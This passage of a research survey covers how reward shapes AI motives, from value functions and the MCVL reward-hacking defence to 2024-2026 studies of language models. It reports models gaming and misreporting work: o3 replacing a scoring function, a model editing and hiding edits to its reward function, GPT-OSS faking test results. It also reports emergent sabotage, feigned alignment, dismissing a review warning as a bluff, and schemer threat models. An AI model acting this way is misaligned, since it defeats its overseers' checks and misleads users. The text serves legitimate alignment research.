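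This could happen in stages. The agent sometimes asks itself what its goals are and makes better plans afterwards, so training raises the score its value function gives to asking. It then learns to check carefully whether each plan would achieve those goals, and does better again. Eventually the value function's scores mostly follow the conclusions of the agent's explicit reasoning. The agent is now pursuing goals stored as beliefs in its world model, and in unfamiliar situations these could differ from anything its value function would have favoured.

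Byrnes replied that a value function doesn't need to understand plans. He described it as roughly a weighted sum:

score of a thought = w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + …

Each c is the strength of some concept in the thought, and each w is how good or bad past rewards have made that concept. In his example, a tired person thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will work, and the more likely and immediate success seems, the stronger the concept of eating candy is in the thought. The value function supplies only the weights. Suppose these are 5 for eating candy and −2 for standing up. If the candy concept has a strength of 0.9, the plan scores 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If the lock looks hard to pick and the strength is only 0.3, the plan scores −0.5 and the person stays in the chair.

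The commenter accepted this for candy but thought long projects were different. Nobody keeps every step towards a distant goal in mind, so an agent might need to store and act on estimates of how much each step is worth. Those estimates could easily differ from the value function, which doesn't make saving 1,000 lives 1,000 times as attractive as saving one. Byrnes thought people rarely work this way. Someone saving up for a car is usually proud from the first day, because other people approve of saving. He agreed that the idea of "high expected utility" could become attractive in itself, but only through its connection with past rewards. If he declared that his utility was the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, he would feel no urge to increase it.

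They also disagreed about whether deference would last. The commenter imagined someone who had learned to enjoy thinking productively and would do it in pursuit of almost any goal. Byrnes answered, as he had to Demski, that rewards would keep revising the value function. For example, a woman who has always liked jazz plays some while depressed, doesn't enjoy it, and learns that there is no point in playing it in that mood. The commenter agreed that this made the example of productive thinking unrealistic.

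Deference could correct scores that conflict with an agent's stated goals, but it doesn't determine which goals the agent will state. If the newspaper robot concludes that its goal is a tidy room, it will go on binning newspapers. If it concludes that its goal is to earn reward, it will switch to cans, and a current-value planner will have become a reward maximiser through its own reasoning. Continued training would favour the second conclusion, because a robot that defers to the goal of earning reward gets the rewards it expects, while one that defers to tidying keeps missing them.

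### Reward as evidence about values

The newspaper robot treats its present values as final, but people often don't. One LessWrong commenter imagined an endless cake in an endless forest of ever more interesting plants. It sounded great, but the commenter thought they might find it empty, and saw such reactions as a guide to their true values. An agent with this attitude would have a reason to listen to correction without wanting reward for its own sake.

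John Wentworth and David Lorell think the human mind works along these lines. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system can learn, by adapting its behaviour to its surroundings, without having any representation of them. To learn about something, it needs a representation of that thing, which it updates to match. They propose that people learn about their own values, and that the brain treats reward signals as the evidence. A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to a fictional character. People can hold beliefs about Harry Potter and find out more about him, although they only ever see him on a page or a screen, and they find out about their values through reward signals in a similar way.

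In a discussion of what the alignment problem is, a defender of the proposal explained how it differs from Byrnes's model. Both models include a component that learns to predict reward. In the proposal, values are a hidden variable inside that predictor, one of several causes of reward. An agent can therefore predict that heroin would bring a huge reward, attribute this to the drug interfering with the reward system, and value heroin no more than before.

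In Lorell's example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and feels bad because of a built-in aversion to ants in the mouth. The aversion explains this low reward, so the reward is weaker evidence of how much the person values the dish, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once you know the sprinklers were on.

The newspaper robot can reason in the same way. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to newspapers mattering, and a 10% probability to its reward sensor being unable to detect paper. It bins a newspaper and gets 0. If newspapers matter, there was only a 10% chance of this, whereas if they don't, it was certain. The probability that they matter falls to

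0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 13%

Thirty newspapers are now worth 3.9 on average, so the robot switches to cans. If it later learns that the sensor can't detect paper, the probability goes back up to 60%, and newspapers are again worth more than cans, 18 to 15. The robot accepts the correction and later reverses it, both times because of what it thinks the reward is evidence of.

Byrnes doubted that the proposal explains how decisions get made. He asked how an agent would pick out the hidden variable that is supposed to control its choices, and what would happen if its world model contained nothing suitable. In his view, the value function is separate from the world model. People's world models also include a picture of their values, but that picture is not their actual value function, just as a mental picture of an arm is not an arm. The defender guessed that the brain has some built-in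 structure for representing values, but did not yet know the details. The discussion also persuaded the defender that people's estimates of their own values can't directly drive their decisions, because people sometimes knowingly act against their values.

An AI designer could build in the connection deliberately. Everitt and Hutter had proposed such an agent in their 2016 paper on avoiding wireheading. It uses its rewards to infer the true utility function, and a further condition stops it from choosing actions to shift that inference.

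Such a condition is needed because an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may interfere with the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). Suppose the newspaper robot can ask one of two people whether newspapers matter. One is honest, and the other says yes to everything. If the robot adopts whatever answer it gets, asking the yes-man guarantees it a score of 30, while asking the honest person gives an average of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24, so it asks the yes-man. A robot that treats the answer as evidence about a fixed fact learns nothing from the yes-man. Newspapers would still score an average of 18 after it asked him, so it prefers to ask the honest person and average 24.

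### Modification-Considering Value Learning

A current-value planner's resistance to correction can also protect it from bad rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built this resistance into standard agents. They define reward hacking as a policy change that raises the agent's observed reward but makes the agent worse at the intended task. Their method, MCVL, tries to block such changes before the agent learns them. It puts into practice the theoretical idea of judging the future by present goals.

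The modified agents store their experiences in a buffer and learn from random samples of it. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL controls what goes into the buffer. When a reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent's networks to forecast how the agent would develop with and without the new experience. It trains one copy on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new experience. Both get the same number of training steps, between 500 and 7,500 in the grid-based tasks.

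The program then runs both copies for n steps from the same starting states in a model of the environment, and scores each run with essentially the planning formula from the first section. The reward model and the value function stay frozen at the agent's current settings during scoring, so the new experience can't influence its own assessment. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as high as the other, the program adds the experience to the buffer. Otherwise, the program discards it and restarts the episode. The agent's own networks keep learning from the buffer, so its evaluator can still change, but only through experiences that passed this test.

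In a task called Box Moving, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. A cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 each time the agent steps on it, but returning to that cell moves the box down. The first time the agent gets this reward, MCVL predicts that learning from it would lead to repeated visits. The frozen reward model doesn't include the 5, so it scores those visits badly for moving the box the wrong way, and MCVL discards the experience. In another version, the cell that gives a reward of 5 is at the top, and using it doesn't interfere with the task. In that version, MCVL accepts every experience and learns the best policy. A simpler rule that discards every surprising reward stops the agent from learning some useful things, and it performed worse.

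The forecast has to extend far enough ahead. Opryshko and colleagues also compared the policy before and after a single training step, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value function has started to rate the new behaviour more highly, and by then the evaluator rates it highly too.

### A guarantee within 2ε

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the error in MCVL's decisions is limited by the error in its evaluator. If the evaluator's score for each copy is within ε of the return that copy would really earn under the intended reward function, the comparison between the two copies is off by at most 2ε, since the evaluator can at worst overrate one by ε and underrate the other by ε. MCVL will therefore reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

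For example, suppose ε is 3. If the copy without the new experience is really worth 50 and the copy with it is worth 43, the first scores at least 47 and the second at most 46, so MCVL rejects the experience. If the second copy is worth 45, it could score 48 while the first scores 47, and MCVL might accept the experience at a loss of 5.

The error has two sources. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε(R) and the value function never by more than ε(Q), and the runs use an accurate model of the environment, then

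ε ≤ ε(R)·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·ε(Q)

Most of the grid tasks used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, so ε = 15.7·ε(R) + 0.21·ε(Q). Rewards in these tasks ran from −1 to 1, and a reward model that could be wrong by 0.1 would add 1.57 to ε. The errors may partly cancel, because the same evaluator scores both copies from the same starting states.

The guarantee depends on ε, which developers can't measure without knowing the intended reward. If they could write that reward down, they wouldn't need MCVL. The guarantee also limits only the damage from each accepted experience, so small losses could add up over a training run.

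### Seven tasks

The researchers tested the method on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Every task had an unintended way to earn extra reward. They compared MCVL with the standard agent and with an "Oracle", a standard agent trained on the intended reward. The last column of the table covers a simpler defence, which freezes the reward model after the initial training and lets the agent learn from the model's predictions without checking any experiences.

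| Task | Intended goal | Source of unintended reward | Did a frozen reward model match the Oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A cell that pays 5 | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without using a forbidden cell | No penalty for the cell when the supervisor is away | No |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes everything look like a watered tomato | No |
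| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds, not rocks, in the goal area | A switch that makes each rock pay 10 | Yes |
| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | 50 for holding the arm in a small region for 15 frames | Yes |
| Ant | Walk forwards | A bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A bonus for running fast with the front end low | Yes |

MCVL did about as well as the Oracle on all seven, while the standard agents learned to hack. On the three robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

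These results are harder to interpret because the frozen reward model matched the Oracle in five tasks. In most tasks, then, a good early reward model was enough without the forecasts. The forecasts made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine out of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst Oracle run. The comparison is unfair in Tomato Watering because MCVL had a more accurate world model. Freezing a reward model stops new rewards from corrupting it, but an agent can still exploit the errors it already has. In one Ant run, the agent found such errors and pushed its predicted return far above anything it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

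### Clean data and an undeceived world model

MCVL needs to start from experience that contains no hacking. For the grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agents in safe versions with the unintended reward removed. For the robots, they used random movements, which hardly ever triggered the bonuses. In Box Moving, 300 steps of safe training were enough in all ten runs, but without any, MCVL did no better than the standard agent. The safe version also has to resemble the real one. When they increased the supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, which changed only how the grid looked, MCVL detected hacks less consistently.

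The newspaper robot shows why the starting point matters. Suppose it uses MCVL and gets a reward of 0 for its first newspaper. A copy that learns from this will bin 15 cans, and a copy that doesn't will bin 30 newspapers. The frozen evaluator scores these outcomes at 15 and 30, so MCVL rejects the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. They mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model had already learned to value the boosts, MCVL wouldn't reject this behaviour.

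In Tomato Watering, standing on the bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so a reward model based on appearances will give this a high score whether or not it is frozen. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this with a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. Hibbard's model-based utility functions relied on the same idea. Because the researchers supplied the accurate model, the experiment doesn't show how an agent could learn one. They tried a learned world model only in Box Moving, where it worked well.

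### An agent that doubts its own reward function

Stuart Armstrong, who also led the work on the pitfalls of learning a reward function, built a small agent that does overturn its own evaluator. It plays a game called Humans, in which small figures enter from the left of the screen and the player has to get them off the right side before they expire. One key makes the leading figure drill through an obstacle. Another makes it explode, which clears the way but kills it and anyone nearby, and a big yellow frowning face appears. A yellow bar at the top grows whenever a figure escapes.

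The agent first learned a reward function from recordings of people playing well. This function was almost perfect at recognising rescues in recordings it hadn't seen before, but it mostly detected the yellow bar growing, which happened at every rescue. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow, so the face scored even higher than a real rescue. When the agent trained a policy on this reward function, the policy blew up one figure after another.

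The agent then compared the scenes that scored highest under its new policy with those that scored highest in the recordings. An image classifier learned to tell them apart almost at once, but took longer to tell the first ten levels from the next ten, so the new scenes differed from the recordings more than the two sets of levels differed from each other. This didn't prove anything was wrong, since the agent could have found a new way to save people. The agent could have stopped here to ask a person, but Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get alone.

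So the agent learned a second reward function from the recordings, with its own explosion scenes added as examples of low reward. A policy trained on the second function pressed the drill key constantly, which is close to the best strategy. The classifier could not easily distinguish this policy's high-scoring scenes from the recorded ones.

That left the agent with two reward functions, and Armstrong tried several ways of using them. The agent saved nearly everyone if it used only the corrected function, or if it judged outcomes by whichever of the two rated them worse. It did almost as well when it averaged the two and gave the corrected function twice the weight. Equal weights made training unstable, and giving the original function twice the weight was disastrous.

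This agent gave up its values because it was programmed to distrust a reward function that gives its highest rewards to scenes unlike those in the recordings. If it had judged the change by the original reward function, it would have kept blowing people up. The agent's rule would also help the newspaper robot if it had recordings of people binning only cans. But the rule could make an agent reject a good strategy just because nobody had used it in the recordings.

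A reader who reran Armstrong's code found that the correction had changed the agent's behaviour without teaching it what a rescue was. The reader tested the original and corrected reward functions on edited scenes. When the bar grew but nobody escaped, the original gave an average score of 0.58 and the corrected one 0.60. When a figure escaped but the bar stayed still, both gave close to 0. Using up to 720 explosion scenes made no difference, because the bar grows at every rescue in real play, so the agent can't learn from explosions that the two are separate. Using as few as 40 edited scenes of rescues with a frozen bar raised the score for such rescues above 0 and lowered the score for the bar alone from 0.52 to 0.19. But a person had to make those scenes, because the agent could never have collected them by playing.

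## 2024 to 2026: What reward hacking shows about a language model's motives

Armstrong's agent had no information about its training. Language models, by contrast, learn from a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. The coding tasks they then train on often contain loopholes. A model is reward hacking when it uses a loophole to get a high score without doing the work. It may do this because it wants reward, but other motives could lead to the same behaviour.

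### One hack, several motives

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes some clear cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time it and compare its output with the correct answer. o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

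When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the first hack followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so the hack wasn't a misunderstanding. On a different task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

However, METR points out that o3 receives no reward for its evaluation scores, and infers that it learned to cheat in training, where cheating had earned reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that this is only one possible explanation. Models can also learn to game tasks from training on documents about reward hacking, and perhaps from well-designed rewards that teach them to be persistent. A model that cheats may therefore never have been rewarded for cheating.

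Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists. Its code simply recognises the three lists used in the tests and returns the right answer for each. At least four motives fit this behaviour, and they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| Motive | The sorting task | An unfamiliar task with a different loophole | A chance to edit the reward without doing any task |
|---|---|---|---|
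| A narrow habit of returning expected outputs | Hardcodes the answers | Works honestly | Ignores it |
| A wish to look successful | Hardcodes the answers | Looks for the loophole | Ignores it, unless the edit makes the work look good |
| A wish for reward | Hardcodes the answers | Looks for the loophole | Takes it |
| A further aim that reward serves, such as avoiding retraining | Hardcodes the answers | Looks for the loophole | Takes it if that serves the aim |

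A model could also have several of these motives at once.

In January 2026 Gerson and Aditya reported an experiment relevant to the first motive. Models played noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent. They gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. A model could spend points on a hint that gave it the best next move, or cheat by interfering with the game's files. As hints required more points, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used fewer of them and cheated more. When a hint required 11 points, winning with one would have left them with 10 − 11 = −1, the same as losing, and they almost never used one.

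A fixed habit of cheating wouldn't change with incentives in this way. But the user had asked the models to score as many points as possible, so a wish to succeed at the task explains the results just as well as a wish for reward. Gerson and Aditya say they haven't proved anything about what the models were thinking.

### A chance to edit the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that learns minor hacks will go on to tamper with its reward. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks, each allowing more serious cheating than the last. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the function that calculated its reward. They never trained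 the model on this task, so training had never reinforced editing the reward function.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model that hadn't trained on the earlier tasks made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Its true rate could still have been as high as about 3 in 100,000, but even then the trained model would have tampered more than 45 times as often. Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, cites the experiment as 8 cases in 33,000, which matches neither Anthropic's 45 nor its seven.

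The conditions favoured tampering. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks, told the model it was in training, and let it plan on a scratchpad it believed nobody would read. A model that wanted reward above all and understood the opportunity should have tampered nearly every time. The result is therefore good evidence that reward was not this model's main aim.

It is weaker evidence against a slight or occasional wish for reward. The model had no practice at editing reward functions, so a learned habit of doing so can't explain the 45 cases. They could come from a general tendency to cheat, or from a wish for reward that rarely affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers trained the model not to be sycophantic, it tampered much less but did not stop, so whatever caused the tampering had some connection with the milder cheating. Anthropic made no claim about how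 models then in everyday use would behave in realistic situations.

### What else a model learns from hacking

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning ordinary reward hacks affects a model's other behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the method. The Anthropic team first told models about some hacks, either in the prompt or through further training on made-up documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real products. The models learned the hacks and also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that this misbehaviour included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share the developers'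 aims.

A wish for reward explains this poorly, since helping a malicious stranger earns none. The model may instead have learned to behave like the sort of character that cheats. One remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. A hack passes the same tests with or without this instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. This fits Turner's argument, described earlier, about which computations a reward strengthens.

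*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. A version that learned to hack tests became more deceptive about its use of tools during training, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with models whose weights are public. The models consistently learned to hack, but their wider misbehaviour varied a lot. One of the worst misbehaved in 65% of trials that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but in only 4% of trials about disrupting a monitoring system. The work also shows that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to its motives. In some runs, the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It still learned to hack, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

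In June 2026 Yudelson and Ivanov reported a more direct test of whether models look for new loopholes. They trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks that needed different hacks, without telling the models about any of the hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would always work. On those tasks, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

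Both models also cheated more than before on tasks they hadn't trained on, but they tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. In a maze task, for example, they often didn't search the computer for the file containing the reward function, though they exploited it successfully when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a variety of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. They found almost none of the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen.

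This points to something between the first two rows of the table. The behaviour is broader than a single habit, but much less persistent than it would be in a model that aims at success or reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that seeks reward can also be bad at finding it. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that their training slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged exploration, and that nearly all their tasks involved software. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found that training on hacks made two models more sensitive to beliefs about what a grader rewards, which we would not expect if they had learned only a fixed set of tricks.

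### Models that mark their own work

A model that sets its own reward can raise it by grading itself generously, without doing the task any better. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and classify film reviews. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it graded itself but received a reward based on an outside measure of accuracy. In the third, it received a reward based on the same outside measure and didn't grade itself.

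The effect was largest for summaries, where accuracy meant how much wording a summary shared with a reference version. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading and no self-assessment, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting prove that an agent that maximises reward would behave this way. Suppose it can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work never gets it more than 0.2. It then loses at least 0.8 for each step of honest work, and it can't make up the loss later because 1 is already the most it can get at any step. Their argument resembles Ring and Orseau's for the delusion box. The proof identifies the best policy for this reward, but it doesn't show that a model that learns the policy is trying to get reward.

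The training method, REINFORCE, can produce the same behaviour without any such aim. It treats the summary and the grade as actions, and adjusts the weights in the direction of

(grade − average reward so far) · [∇log π(summary) + ∇log π(grade)]

Grades above the average become more probable, so training will push the grades towards 1 even if the model doesn't represent them as affecting anything. The same first bracket scales the update for the summary, so training reinforces a bad summary with a grade of 1 as much as a good one with the same grade. This would explain why the summaries didn't improve.

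The models whose self-grades did not affect their reward saw the same prompt. They also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55 on average, compared with about 0.92 for the models whose grades set their reward. Making the grade the reward therefore caused much of the inflation, but the difference would appear whether the models had learned a habit of giving high grades or a desire for reward. A better test of motive would be to tell a trained model that low grades now bring more reward. A model acting from habit would keep giving itself high grades, whereas one that wanted reward and believed the message would lower them. Africa and Ting report no such test.

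Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give another example of how reinforcement can favour hacks whether or not the model wants reward. They turned small grid tasks, including Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering from the MCVL experiments, into text for language models. Training on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve a hidden score for safe behaviour, so the gap between the two grew. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' early competence, which led them to quickly find something that earned reward and settle on it before they came across the safer policy.

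Good behaviour can also mislead an observer. In one task, a tile could shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewarded agents that didn't avoid it. The model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but only because it mistook the letter on the tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked up the object.

### Turner's distinction and his predictions

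Reports of reward hacking led people to ask Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He drafted a post conceding that it was partly wrong, then remembered that the essay was about something else. In a later essay, he separates two behaviours that researchers had both called "reward hacking" since 2016. Reward optimisation is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that produces it. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hardcoding test answers. He argues that almost all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, and he cites the rarity of tampering in Anthropic's experiment as evidence for his original claim.

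He doesn't think a model's talk about reward settles the matter either. If it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may only mean that it wants to do well, or it may be copying what it has read about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. His 2022 essay argued only that reward for its own sake would not become a trained agent's main aim.

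The distinction is useful, but some hacks blur it. When o3 replaced METR's scoring function, it was gaming a task. If a model did the same in training, where the scoring function determined the reward, it would be tampering with its reward mechanism. GPT-OSS did something close to this when it replaced the program that ran its tests. A model could write the same code for the same motive in an evaluation and in training, so tampering alone doesn't show that it cares about the reward signal.

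Turner now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward than he thought in 2022, for three reasons. Models may have learned from their training data that clever AIs always want reward, and may act that way because they classify themselves as clever AIs. Giving a language model a chosen priority also seems easier than he had expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to. The third reason is his concession, described earlier, that pretraining gives models the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

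He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce an agent that optimises reward. The prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward over 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
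- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and doesn't merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

His other prediction, about the cause, fails only if his first prediction fails and at least one of three further conditions is met. One is that researchers replicate the result in a model that had never read about AI. Another is that they show the behaviour persists after they have reliably removed the model's stereotypes of AI behaving badly. The third is that a credible analysis shows the behaviour arose from reinforcement learning alone, and not from imitating what a misaligned AI would do.

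Anthropic's 2024 model falls far short of the 70% threshold. The reward-hacking models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained might do better on the third condition, but cheating on a coding task isn't the same as choosing reward over a completed task. The criteria are also narrower than Turner's idea of reward optimisation, which he says includes choosing actions because they maximise reward, even without tampering. A model could predict what each grader will reward and produce exactly that, without ever tampering with the reward mechanism. It would be a reward maximiser in the sense used here, but Turner's predictions would still hold.

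### Which motives training favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* approaches the question from the other direction, by asking which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that training strengthens. It defines a motive as something in the model that favours actions it expects to lead to a particular result. This is only a way to predict behaviour, and the network need not contain anything that looks like a desire. In its example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the chain of causes runs

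tests passed and reward-model score → reward → return on the action → influence in deployment → long-term results

A motive's influence in deployment is how much it affects the model's behaviour once people are using the model. A motive aimed at any point on the chain can gain influence if pursuing that point leads to high reward.

Suppose 3 of 100 tests are faulty and reject correct code. A model whose only goal is to write correct code passes 97. Three other models pass all 100: one whose goal is reward, one whose goal is long-term power and which pursues high reward as a way to get it, and one whose goal is correct code but which has a habit of hardcoding the answers to faulty tests. Because these three get the same score, training on the scores doesn't favour any one of them over the others.

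Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind this account, calls a model a "fitness-seeker" if its goal is influence in deployment or something that leads directly to it. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes three main types, which the table compares with the other two possibilities.

| Type of model | What it wants | Would it misbehave for a high reward now if developers would then retrain it? |
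|---|---|---|
| Seeker of reward on the episode | High reward for the current episode | Yes |
| Seeker of return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the current action | Yes |
| Seeker of influence in deployment | To remain the model, or part of the model, that people use | No |
| Schemer | A long-term aim that influence serves | Only if it helps the aim |
| Mixture of narrower drives | Several things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | It depends on the drives |

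The first two types behave alike when a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, because every action then has the same return. They can behave differently if developers score each action separately. If an action could earn an extra point but make a later action lose two, a model that sought return on the action would take the point, whereas a model that cared about the total would not.

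Training may also favour a motive only until the model gains certain abilities. Suppose a model wants a high number in the training logs. While it can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If it learns to edit the logs without changing the reward that training uses, the edits earn no reward, and the motive loses its advantage.

A model could earn the maximum reward with any of several motives, so which one it learns also depends on what kinds of computation a network learns easily. A single aim that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters than a long list of habits. There are far more possible long-term aims than kinds of fitness-seeker, so schemers are more likely if training picks among them more or less at random. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its aim, and this reasoning takes time and may fade if training never requires it. Narrow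 habits take even less time. These factors favour different motives, and nobody has measured how much each factor matters.

More varied training makes a model less likely to develop a mixture of habits, as in the toy model of reward-seeking described earlier. The toolkit that Yudelson and Ivanov found would be such a mixture, and they suspect that their models may have failed to develop anything more general partly because the training wasn't varied enough. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a few narrower drives may be enough to earn high reward.

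Models also don't train for long enough to reach the maximum reward. Many finish training without trying hacks that would have earned them more, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. The account therefore doesn't predict that models will end up with the motive that earns the most reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that the original account leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

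Checkpoints from o3's training show how hard it is to apply the classification to a real model. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) tested the model with direct instructions that conflicted with hints that an odd number would earn more reward. Before any safety training, the model followed the hints more often late in reinforcement learning than early on. It even decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes decided the warning was a bluff and used the hint anyway.

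One commenter thought that only something close to a seeker of reward on the episode would do this, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid giving itself away. The researcher who ran the tests disagreed, because the model had not yet had any training that penalised it for seeming misaligned and so had little reason to hide. A model with a long-term aim could also have learned to go straight for reward without thinking about the aim each time, because that had always worked. Or it might have judged, perhaps correctly, that such cheating would not stop the company from releasing it. The researcher doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term aim, given its limited ability to carry out long tasks, but thought that nobody could yet tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

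## 2026: Measuring whether language models act on what they think is rewarded

The written reasoning of o3's checkpoints did not settle why they followed hints about reward. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, published a behavioural test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They change what a model believes about its grader, then check whether the model acts differently. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches a released model. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else.

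A test can identify a reward-seeker only if the grader rewards something different from what the model's developers or users want.

### Two copies of the same model

The researchers start with a choice that has no right answer, such as how to build a list in the programming language Python. A list comprehension does it in one line, while a for-loop adds the items one at a time. A language model then writes thousands of invented news articles, staff memos and academic papers about a world in which OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores for comprehensions, while users prefer loops. One copy of the model under study trains to predict this text, much as it did in pretraining. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy gets about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users.

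None of the documents describes an AI model acting on these preferences, because the copies might simply imitate it. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses a comprehension. For a feature f,

grader gap = rate of f in the copy where the grader prefers f and the rival doesn't − rate of f in the copy where the rival prefers f and the grader doesn't

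The rates in this table are invented to show how the formula works:

| Whom the model tries to please | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Neither | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A gap in percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already near 0 or 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but multiplies the odds by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. So for most comparisons the researchers use the difference in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). In the first row of the table, this difference is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 1.25.

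Planting a belief about the grader alone would not show whom the model wants to please. Suppose a model reads only that the grader likes comprehensions, and its rate of using them rises from 55% to 70%. It may want to please the grader, or it may want to please users and have inferred that they like comprehensions too. The researchers ran into this problem in early experiments, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read invented documents about a European law that required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and started using comprehensions. If the documents also give the rival the opposite preference, a model that serves the rival has no reason to infer that the rival likes comprehensions.

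### Why not just tell the model?

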